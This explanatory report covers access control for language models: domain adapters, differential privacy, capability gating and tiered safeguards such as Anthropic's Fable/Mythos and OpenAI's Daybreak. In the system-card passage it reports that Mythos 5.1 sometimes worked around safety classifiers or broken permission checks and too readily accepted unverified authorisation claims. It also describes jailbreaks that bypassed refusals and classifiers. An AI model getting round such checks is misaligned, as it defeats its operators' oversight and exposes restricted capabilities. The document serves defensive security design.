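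In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new token could confine bad behaviour. A new token has no meaning to a model, so they first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" context. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly when the token was present and normally otherwise. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

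The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. Across six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The token therefore reduced the behaviour but didn't confine it to the other context. The method didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment.

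Prompts similar to those in the training data also increased misalignment when the token was absent. These tests involved no forged markers, so authentication would have made no difference. A clerk with a genuine login and an honest question can receive the planners' policy because the question resembles the ones planners ask.

Some of the advice in O'Brien and colleagues' training data was in German or Shakespearean English, and these styles carried over to answers without the token. The researchers wanted this because they aimed to keep harmless traits while confining harmful ones. The headquarters might not want it, because its planners' abbreviations could appear in letters to suppliers unless the training also taught the model that they belong to the planning domain.

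Even with authentication, the model also has to interpret contexts that contain signs of both domains. Suppose a planner asks for a letter to a supplier. The token identifies a planner, but the letter is for someone outside the headquarters, so the model has to decide whether to write as it would for a planner or for a clerk. The application can help by asking who will read the answer and marking the reader separately from the user. If a planner hands a conversation to a clerk, the earlier turns still contain the planners' token and the answers written under it. The application should start a new context for the clerk instead of adding a second marker to the old one.

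## What if the weights have learned one domain's secrets?

A reserved token can indicate whom the model is serving, but it can't remove anything from the weights. This limit matters only if the training data contains secrets, which the Pentagon may soon allow. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Some models could already read classified documents in their context. Training would embed material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

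The companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and only with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department used the same copy of a model trained on classified data, people could receive information above their clearance. Mehta was not concerned about the secrets becoming public, since the trained copies would be for military use only.

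It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. OpenAI's February 2026 contract for classified networks has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacked out all of the section's text before releasing the contract. "Refinement" could mean training on classified documents, or only adjusting how often the model refuses.

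The Information Security Oversight Office, which sets US government standards for protecting classified information, issued a notice on AI in the same month as the report. ISOO (2026) applies existing rules to AI systems and forbids staff to enter classified information into any system connected to an unaccredited environment. The notice distinguishes between systems that may update their parameters using new data and systems that stay fixed, but it has no specific rule for weights trained on secrets. Fortune (2026) describes the military's difficulty as an extreme case of a problem that affects anyone who uses a ready-made language model with confidential data.

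### Why a clean context no longer helps

Let $D_L$ be the clerks' documents and $D_H$ the planners'. If a developer trains one model on both with a training procedure $T$, the weights are $W = T(D_L, D_H)$, and the answer to a clerk is

$O = F(T(D_L, D_H), A(q, M), r, S)$.

Headquarters can filter the clerk's documents, wipe the caches and start a new conversation, but $D_H$ is still in the formula. Software that tracks labels would have to either block all the clerks' answers or ignore the label on the weights.

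Models can repeat their training text word for word. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually switched to printing passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel after they bypassed its refusals. A famous novel appears many times in the training data, which makes it much easier to memorise than a memo that appears once. But a timetable may also appear more than once, because people copy it into orders, emails and slides.

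A model can also reveal a secret without memorising any sentence. Suppose a clerk asks it to guess the month of the next big railway move. Before training on the planners' files, it names each month about 8% of the time. Afterwards it names March 20% of the time and every other month about 7%. No single answer is reliable, but if the clerk asks 100 times, March will come up most often. The developer can train the model to refuse the question, but a clerk may get around the refusal, just as users get around prompt rules.

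### Why train on secrets at all?

The planners' assistant can already search their documents and add the relevant ones to its context, where ordinary permissions apply. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2024), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues argue that training is still useful for learning a group's terminology and writing style, or for combining knowledge from many documents. Retrieved text also makes every request longer and more expensive. Some models, such as image classifiers, have no obvious way to use retrieved examples.

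They measured the benefit by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. If $P(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over $n$ tokens is

$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i)\right)$.

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from 50 Reddit forums. It consistently did better after training on the forums' own text.

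That comparison was with a model trained only on public data, so it doesn't show how much training adds to a good search system. Newer models can also use longer contexts than GPT-2 could. For a single fact such as the brigade's date, search seems the better choice, because when the date changes, planners can correct a document in a minute, but changing the weights would require retraining. Training makes more sense for the abbreviations and routines that appear throughout the planners' files. But those files also contain dates, and the developer can't easily make the model learn the abbreviations and routines without the dates.

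### One adapter per domain

Developers can use secret training data more safely if they keep what the model learns from each domain in separate parameters. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, do this with LoRA adapters. The base model stays fixed, and each domain gets its own small matrices $A_d$ and $B_d$, which change the result of a layer with weights $W_0$ and input $x$ to

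$y = W_0 x + B_d A_d x$.

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter has two tables of 4,096 by 16, which contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a 140 GB model takes about 1.1 GB.

In the simplest design, Activate, each domain has one adapter. During training, each small batch of examples comes from a single domain, and the domain's identifier determines which adapter the batch changes. When a clerk sends a request, the login system looks up the clerk's domains and attaches the list to the request. The clerk can't see or edit this list. The server then loads the clerks' adapter and leaves the planners' adapter out of the calculation.

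Planners may read both domains, so they could use both adapters. Activate averages the adapters' results inside the model. With $k$ adapters, the layer computes

$y = W_0 x + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i A_i x$.

Jayaraman and colleagues found that the adapters interfered with one another and that performance collapsed when more than two domains were combined. One likely reason is that each adapter learned to work with the base model alone. Averaging the adapters leaves each with only a fraction of its normal strength and gives the next layer a mixture that no adapter encountered in training. This lowers the quality of the answers but does not compromise secrecy, because the server still uses only adapters the planner is allowed to use.

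In Jayaraman and colleagues' second design, Merge, the developer trains one adapter per domain, then merges their weights in advance for each combination of domains that some user may read. They tried several merging methods and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength, because it performed better and more reliably. Merging worked better than averaging during a request, but quality still declined as they merged more adapters.

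Union, the third design, gave the best results. For each combination of domains, the developer trains a new adapter on all the documents in that combination. The adapter learns from the documents together, so nothing has to be merged afterwards. But the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Each of $n$ domains is either in a combination or not, which gives

$2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2 = 2^n$

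possibilities, or $2^n - 1$ without the empty one. Three domains need at most 7 adapters, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million. With ten domains, 512 of the combinations include any given domain, so the developer might train on the same document 512 times. At 1.1 GB each, the 1,023 adapters would take about 1,100 GB of storage, not much less than the 1,260 GB for nine extra copies of the model.

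Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer adapters, because only some combinations have users. The headquarters needs two, one for clerks' documents alone and one for clerks' and planners' documents together. An organisation with ten clearance levels, where each level may read everything below it, needs ten. A law firm whose staff each work for a different selection of clients is closer to the worst case.

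Each of these adapters works only with the base model it was trained on. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants several models because the leading one changes "every month". If the department changed models that often, it would have to train a new set of adapters on the classified data each time.

### Selecting from permitted experts

Tiwari and colleagues avoid training for every combination by choosing among separate parts during the request. They train one small module, called an expert, on each domain. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, all the experts learn from the same pool of data, but here only one expert learns from any given domain. When a request arrives, a selection step chooses the few permitted experts that are most relevant to it. The model then either merges their parameters or combines their predictions. In a simple combination, if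 expert $j$ gives token $t$ the probability $P_j(t)$, the result is

$P(t) = \sum_j w_j P_j(t)$,

where the shares $w_j$ add up to 1.

The selection step can itself leak information. Suppose it picks the three most relevant experts from the whole headquarters and then removes any that the clerk isn't allowed to use. A clerk asks about cranes at the port, and the planners' expert ranks second. The clerk gets an answer from two experts instead of three, which suggests that the planners have been writing about the port. Removing the forbidden experts before the ranking prevents this leak.

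If the developer trained the selection step on everyone's documents, its parameters may reflect the planners' files. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed three selection methods that use only information from the domains the user may access. The shares $w_j$ must also depend only on that information.

They built the system into GPT-2 and OPT, a model from Meta, and treated Reddit forums and GitHub code repositories as security domains. Compared with training only on public data, perplexity improved by 38% on the forum text and by 44% to 62% on code. If that means a 38% reduction, it is equivalent to narrowing the next token from 20 equally likely options to about 12. When the experts ran in parallel, responses took at most 1.9% longer than with an insecure model. That figure doesn't include the cost of the extra processors needed to run several experts at once.

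Tiwari and colleagues got good results from combining several domains during a request, whereas Activate failed with more than two. A plausible explanation is that Tiwari's team used only the most relevant experts and combined finished predictions or parameters, while Activate averaged results inside the network. This is only a guess, because the two papers used different models and data. Neither tested a model nearly as large as those on the Pentagon's classified networks; Jayaraman and colleagues, for example, used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

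Separate parts also make it easier to remove a domain. If a client leaves the law firm, the firm can delete that client's expert. With Union, it would have to delete every adapter trained on a combination that included the client's files.

### What the designs prove

Suppose the developer trains each domain's expert or adapter only on that domain's documents, so that $E_j = T(W_0, D_j)$. If a user may access the domains in the list $a$, the answer is

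$O = F(W_0, \{E_j : j \in a\}, C, r, S)$.

The two-run proof still works if the planners' training documents also differ, giving the date as March in one run and May in the other. The planners' adapter then differs between the runs, but the base model and the clerks' adapter are the same. If the selection step depends only on the base model, the clerks' adapter and the clerk's request, it gives the same result in both runs. The clerk then gets the same answer, provided the proof's other assumptions hold.

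Tiwari and colleagues define non-interference for training in these terms. For any two collections of training data $D$ and $D'$ that agree on every domain in $a$, every request $x$ and every answer $o$,

$P(o \mid x, a, D) = P(o \mid x, a, D')$.

Unlike the guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus*, this definition also covers whether and when an answer ends.

Jayaraman and colleagues prove their design correct in the narrower sense that every response is "relevant". A response is relevant if the model produced it using only parameters from the user's permitted domains and parameters that belong to no domain. They also propose metrics that auditors can use to check whether a real system separates its domains properly.

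Both designs need a clean base model because of the allowance for parameters that belong to no domain. If a developer had trained the base model on the planners' timetable by mistake, a clerk could receive the exact date in a response that still counted as relevant. A vendor that trains on the public web may also have included leaked classified documents without knowing it. The headquarters can't check this by examining the adapters, and few vendors let customers examine all their training data.

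Other shared parts must not have learned any domain's secrets either. A safeguard classifier trained on all domains' documents might block a clerk's letter about March and so reveal the secret, even though the clerks' adapter doesn't contain it.

The KV cache creates another risk, because its contents depend on the weights as well as the tokens. If the cache keys cover only the tokens, a clerk's request could reuse blocks that the server computed with the planners' adapter. The planners' training data could then affect the words of the clerk's answer as well as its timing. The operator has to include the adapter's identity in each key or give each domain its own cache. GIFT, the monitor that tracks who owns data on the processor, would need a similar change, because it marks weights as common to everyone.

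The proof also assumes that officials sort the training data correctly. If someone saves the timetable in the clerks' folder, the system allows the clerks' adapter to train on it. In a memo dated 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote that outdated procedures cause "incorrect classifications". ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that an Air Force notice in August mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-assisted classification tools, with a limited version due within 180 days.

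Overclassifying a document is the safer mistake, since it only deprives the clerks' adapter of useful text. Underclassifying one is worse in training than in a document store. In a store, the document can affect an answer only when a search finds it, and an administrator can delete it once somebody notices. After the adapter has been trained on the document, any of its answers can be affected, and the developer has to retrain the adapter to remove it. If officials underclassify one document in 10,000 and the clerks' collection has 100,000, about ten secret documents will end up in the adapter's training data.

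### Limiting what each record can reveal

Differential privacy allows every user to share the same weights but limits how much any one training record can influence them. In the usual method, the developer caps each record's effect on every training step and adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of documents that differ in only one record. For any set of possible results $E$, training must satisfy

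$P(T(D) \in E) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(T(D') \in E)$.

Practical methods usually also allow a tiny probability that this limit fails. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection, and when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the record has no effect.

The limit covers anything people do with the finished weights, so a thousand clerks asking a thousand questions each can't exceed it. A prompt rule has no such limit. But differential privacy protects single records, and the timetable may appear in many. If $g$ records contain the date, the exponent becomes $g\varepsilon$. Suppose all twelve months seem equally likely to the clerks at first. The model can then make them at most

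$\frac{e^{g\varepsilon}}{e^{g\varepsilon} + 11}$

certain of the right month. Without the model, their certainty is 8.3%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Date in 1 record | Date in 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 19.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker would usually learn less. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies that trained GPT-2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ for individual examples and lost 1% to 40% of its accuracy. In the table, that setting guarantees almost nothing about the timetable. Protecting a whole domain would be much harder, because each Reddit domain contained 3,000 to 900,000 examples.

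Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for this purpose. They argue that a system either achieves access control or doesn't, so a probabilistic guarantee is not enough. Tiwari and colleagues object that differential privacy restricts everyone equally. If a clerk can't learn from the model that the brigade moves in March, neither can a planner. Planners would benefit only from patterns common to many records, such as how long a brigade usually takes to load a train.

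The second objection seems decisive when a group needs its own secrets from the model. The first is less convincing as a general rule, because separate adapters achieve zero leakage only if their assumptions hold, and an organisation can't be certain that every document is in the right folder. The proof doesn't cover the ten misfiled documents, but differential privacy would still limit what each could reveal. Tiwari and colleagues also consider differential privacy more practical when a service has millions of users and each is a separate domain, since training an adapter for every user could be too expensive.

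The headquarters could combine the two methods by training the planners' adapter normally, keeping it away from the clerks, and training the clerks' adapter with differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one misfiled copy of the timetable could raise the clerks' certainty about the month from 8.3% to at most 9.1%. The clerks' assistant would probably become less accurate, but the planners' assistant would be unaffected. If someone misfiled all 20 copies, the limit would rise to 40.2%, so the headquarters would also need to search the clerks' documents for duplicates before training.

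## Can the same weights serve a capability to one domain and withhold it from another?

Keeping secrets out of the clerks' adapter doesn't stop the clerks from getting attack code, because the base model learned to find software flaws from public text.

A developer can withhold the skill in three ways. Software around the model can block the clerks' requests without changing the weights. The server can switch off part of the model's computation whenever a clerk makes a request, which is called capability gating. Or the developer can design the original training so that the skill is concentrated in a part of the model that the server can leave out. For each method, headquarters would want to know whether the skill is absent or only withheld, what a clerk must not have for the boundary to hold, and whether anyone has made the method work on a frontier model.

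### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5.

The main safeguards are classifiers that check conversations for three subjects: cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. Leaving out the seed and the serving state, the user gets

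$O = F(W_{\text{Fable}}, C)$ if $s(C) < t$, and $O = F(W_{\text{Opus}}, C)$ otherwise,

where $s(C)$ is the classifier's suspicion score for the context and $t$ is the threshold. For approved cyber-defenders, Anthropic lifts the cyber rule, and the same weights answer the requests that it would have diverted.

Anthropic can set the rules separately for each group. It planned to give some biology researchers a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Turning each of these two sets of safeguards on or off allows four policies, and adding a policy requires no new copy of the model.

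Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the clerks held 10,000 sessions a month and 5% triggered a classifier, 500 would include an answer from the weaker model. If five of those involved real attempts at misuse, the other 495 would be false alarms. The fallback makes a false alarm less annoying because the clerk still gets an answer.

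In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but those tests included no attempts to evade them. An outside partner tested evasion by sending single harmful requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a prompt to get past safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (one that works for a wide range of harmful requests), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect an attack before it spreads.

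Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to detect such attacks. If the headquarters bought this service, the stored traffic would include its planners' prompts, so withholding a capability from some users creates more application state to protect.

### The weakness that Amazon reported

The boundary was in dispute within three days of the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of a report of these findings, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

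Anthropic argues that the weakness was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also says the classifiers have a deliberate safety margin, blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. Anthropic places Amazon's finding in that margin. The company is assessing its own product, although it reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also considered the safeguards very strong.

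Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block others. The capability is still in the weights, so each new way past the classifier needs another fix.

### Who gets the permissive version

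On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 blocks much the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic thus opened much the same kind of task to the public less than three months after Amazon's report. A boundary around a capability depends on a policy, which can change while the technology stays the same.

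Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for cyber-security "in the near future". All enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. They benefit from the stronger configuration but cannot send it arbitrary requests. The headquarters could offer its clerks a similar tool for checking its booking software.

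Two findings in the system card matter for any boundary outside the weights. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so permission should come from the user's account and never from the conversation. Anthropic's monitoring also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. These and a related fault affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 100 a month on a service with a million monthly completions.

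OpenAI started a similar scheme in February. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the scheme as a pilot for defenders, alongside stronger safeguards for all users. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was moving from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams, whereas only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

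OpenAI's scheme now belongs to a product suite called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, approved users are in one of two tiers, Blue or Red:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
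| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and it is switched on for the request. In OpenAI's Codex app, the switch is off by default. A planner who leaves it off while writing to a supplier gets the same safeguards as a clerk, which is sensible because the letter doesn't need attack code. But if the headquarters sent everyone's requests through one project with Daybreak on, the clerks would get the safeguards meant for the planners.

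Choosing Red doesn't switch the user to a different model, so for the general models the tiers seem to differ only in their safeguards. The Cyber models also differ in their weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to discover unknown flaws, chain exploits together and refuse fewer risky requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) adds that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. With separate weights, a clerk who defeats every safeguard on the general model still doesn't get what the extra training added, but OpenAI has to train and host another model.

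### Switching off part of the calculation

A classifier works beside a model that keeps its full ability. In January 2026, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues proposed in *No More, No Less* that the server should instead reduce the model's ability for each request. They borrow computer security's principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access a task requires. In their version, "privilege" means how much of the model's internal computation a request can use.

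A layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. Rauba and colleagues replace such a table $W$ with a product of two smaller ones, $W \approx BA$, and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$.

Each term measures one feature of the input and adds a matching contribution to the output. The number of terms used is called the rank. If the full table has 1,000 terms and the clerks get $g = 700$, the server leaves out the last 300. The ranks are nested, so every direction the layer can write in at 700 is also available at 800. The server can change the rank between requests without changing the stored weights, and raising it restores the missing terms.

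Cutting terms from a finished model can make its text incoherent, so Rauba and colleagues train the model further. In each training step, they run it once at full rank and once at a randomly chosen lower rank, then adjust the tables to improve both results.

They divide control of the rank among three components. A monitor collects signals about the request, an allocator turns them into a value of $g$, and an enforcer applies that value in the layers. For the headquarters, the safest signal is the clerk's login. If the allocator also relied on the wording of the question, a clerk could try rewording it to get a higher rank.

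In tests with Pythia-1B, lowering the rank reduced accuracy on hard bracket-matching puzzles first and left accuracy on easy ones nearly unchanged. This could help if writing attack code were the hardest task anyone gave the model, but the clerks' railway scheduling is hard too, and a single setting for the whole model would damage both. Rauba and colleagues also tried lowering the rank only in selected layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found combinations that reduced accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other school subjects. They warn that clever prompts or further training might recover the suppressed abilities.

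### How restrictions combine

Organisations rarely have only one restriction. In *Capability-Gated Language Models* (September 2026), Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata give each principal a profile that sets a separate level for each of many tables. On Qwen3-1.7B, they had three adjustable tables in each of the model's 28 layers. These 84 controls, with ten levels each, allow $10^{84}$ profiles.

One profile ranks below another if none of its levels is higher. Like Denning's security classes, the profiles form a lattice. If two profiles $p$ and $q$ have the levels $p_k$ and $q_k$ on control $k$, the meet takes the lower level and the join takes the higher:

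$(p \wedge q)_k = \min(p_k, q_k)$ and $(p \vee q)_k = \max(p_k, q_k)$.

Suppose there are only three controls, with 10 as the full level. The profile that suppresses cyber-attacks is $(3, 10, 10)$, and the one that suppresses dangerous biology is $(10, 5, 10)$. A clerk who is allowed neither capability needs both reductions, so the server uses the meet, which takes the lower level for each control and gives $(3, 5, 10)$.

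Collusion works in the opposite direction. Eva and Tom are both clerks without permission for cyber-attacks, but the developer has suppressed the skill differently for each, giving Eva the profile $(3, 10, 10)$ and Tom $(10, 10, 4)$. They can send every question to both accounts and keep the better answer, so they do at least as well on each question as the better of the two profiles. The lowest profile that covers both is the join, $(10, 10, 10)$, which is the unrestricted model. Testing the two profiles separately therefore can't establish that the pair is safe, so the developer has to test the join. This is a cautious standard because neither clerk can run the model at that setting.

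The headquarters could avoid much of this problem by using the same cyber setting for everyone without cyber permission. If Eva also lacks biology permission and has $(3, 5, 10)$, while Tom has $(3, 10, 10)$, their join still has a 3 in the first position. In the experiments, the biology and chemistry profiles happened to share two controls, and their join kept some of the suppression in both subjects.

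Vanagas and colleagues prove that suppression survives further restrictions if lowering a level never makes the model better at the forbidden subject. Let $\text{acc}(p)$ be the model's accuracy in that subject under profile $p$. The meet is no higher than either profile, so

$\text{acc}(p \wedge q) \leq \min(\text{acc}(p), \text{acc}(q))$.

The condition does not always hold. Lowering one control at a time raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. This may be because the server removed a term that was pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

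No similar guarantee is possible for the skills that a clerk should keep. Suppose the model scores the right answer 1.0 higher than the best wrong one, and each of two restrictions reduces this lead by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, with a lead of 0.4, but answers wrongly under both, because the lead falls to −0.2. If every question has the same lead, two restrictions that each cause no errors can together make every answer wrong.

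### What the gates did to Qwen3-1.7B

Vanagas and colleagues tested the profiles on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber-security. They searched for good profiles on half the questions and measured the final results once on the other half. They limited each profile to a 10% increase in perplexity on ordinary text. The accuracies below are for the second half, calculated from the published reductions. Guessing would score 25%.

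| Profile | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber-security | Perplexity compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.1% | 47.8% | 41.6% | 1.00 |
| Biology restricted | 61.3% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 1.09 |
| Chemistry restricted | 61.2% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 1.10 |
| Cyber-security restricted | 61.3% | 42.9% | 42.6% | 1.12 |
| Biology and chemistry restricted | 58.3% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 1.18 |
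| All three restricted | 59.0% | 38.8% | 41.3% | 1.37 |

These reductions are far too small to withhold anything. A user without permission for biology still gets 61.3% of the questions right, about nine tenths of the way from guessing to the full model's score. The profiles are also not very selective. All three single restrictions lowered the biology score by almost the same amount, and the cyber-security restriction lowered the scores for both other subjects but not for cyber-security.

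The chemistry profile reduced accuracy by 16.0 points on the half of the questions used for the search, but by only 5.3 points on the other half, which were new. A developer who reported only the first figure would have overstated the protection by a factor of three.

Combining restrictions roughly preserved the suppression. In 145 of 180 comparisons on the second half, adding another restriction left the original suppression at least as strong. No tested combination weakened it by more than 2.4 points, and none of those losses was statistically significant. But because the suppression was already weak, these results are better evidence about how such restrictions combine than about whether they protect anyone.

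The damage to useful skills was clearer. Combining all three restrictions raised perplexity by 37%, well over the limit. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, each restriction alone changed accuracy on a group of unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by at most 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1 points.

No cyber profile met the fluency limit. Of those that reduced cyber accuracy during the search, the one that raised perplexity least still raised it by 12%, and it had no effect on new questions. To find out why, Vanagas and colleagues tried each control alone at each reduced level. Among the settings within the limit, even a strong one affected cyber answers only 36% as much as the average for biology and chemistry. Part of the reason was that the model answered fewer cyber-security questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall. On matched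 sets of 87 questions that it had originally answered correctly, the controls affected cyber-security about as much as biology. The controls also left out attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The failure therefore doesn't prove that cyber skills can't be separated from the model's other skills.

To check whether a profile had removed knowledge or hidden it, Vanagas and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the right answer from the model's internal state. The probe's accuracy fell about as far as the model's own, which suggests that the lost knowledge was removed. Because these reductions were small, the probe could still read most of the knowledge. A proposed method for detecting hidden knowledge from the model's answers alone failed on new questions. All these results also assume that users can only send questions and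 can't change the weights, and they didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the gate.

### Training a removable part

Both methods so far start with a model that already has the skill. With data filtering, a developer avoids teaching the skill by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separately trained models of this kind a gold standard for access control. But every combination of permitted skills requires its own training run.

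Their alternative, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), produces all the combinations in one run. Each layer has a large core that is always on and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$,

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which learn from it:

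- For general text, the core and the other shared weights learn. In some batches, the trainer also switches on one random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
- For text about cyber-security, the core and the cyber module both run. The module always learns from the batch, while the shared weights learn from only a certain share of such batches, half of them in the main experiment.
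- Modules for other sensitive subjects neither run nor learn.

When a clerk logs in, the server sets $m_{\text{cyber}} = 0$ and the cyber module takes no part in the answer.

GRAM lets the shared weights learn from some of the cyber text. A higher share makes the model better at the permitted subject but separates the subjects less cleanly. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has begun to specialise, most further learning on its subject collects there. GRAM is still unsuitable for the planners' secrets, because the shared weights would depend on the secret documents and the two-run proof would fail. Reducing the share to zero wouldn't be enough, because the shared weights also learn while random modules are on. Separate adapters on a clean base model avoid this problem.

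### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues express a model's skill in a subject as a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how well it predicts texts on the subject after each training step. Let $\ell(M, D_i)$ be the prediction error of model $M$ on subject $i$, and let $L_i^{-1}$ give the step at which the ordinary model, $M_0$, reached a given error. Then

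$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \dfrac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_0, D_i))}$.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 24,000 steps. If GRAM without its cyber module predicts cyber papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 12,000, its ratio for cyber is 0.5. Permitted subjects should score about 1, and removed subjects should score as low as possible.

They also fine-tuned each model on a few examples of the removed subject. A clerk can't do this through a chat window, but it shows whether the skill was hidden just below the surface. The first experiment used a small model and children's stories, with four story topics in the role of sensitive subjects:

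| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, which suppresses a skill after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. Even the filtered models improved with fine-tuning, since they learned from the new examples. GRAM recovered about as much as they did, so it probably didn't retain much more hidden knowledge than they did. After MaxEnt, the skill came back almost completely.

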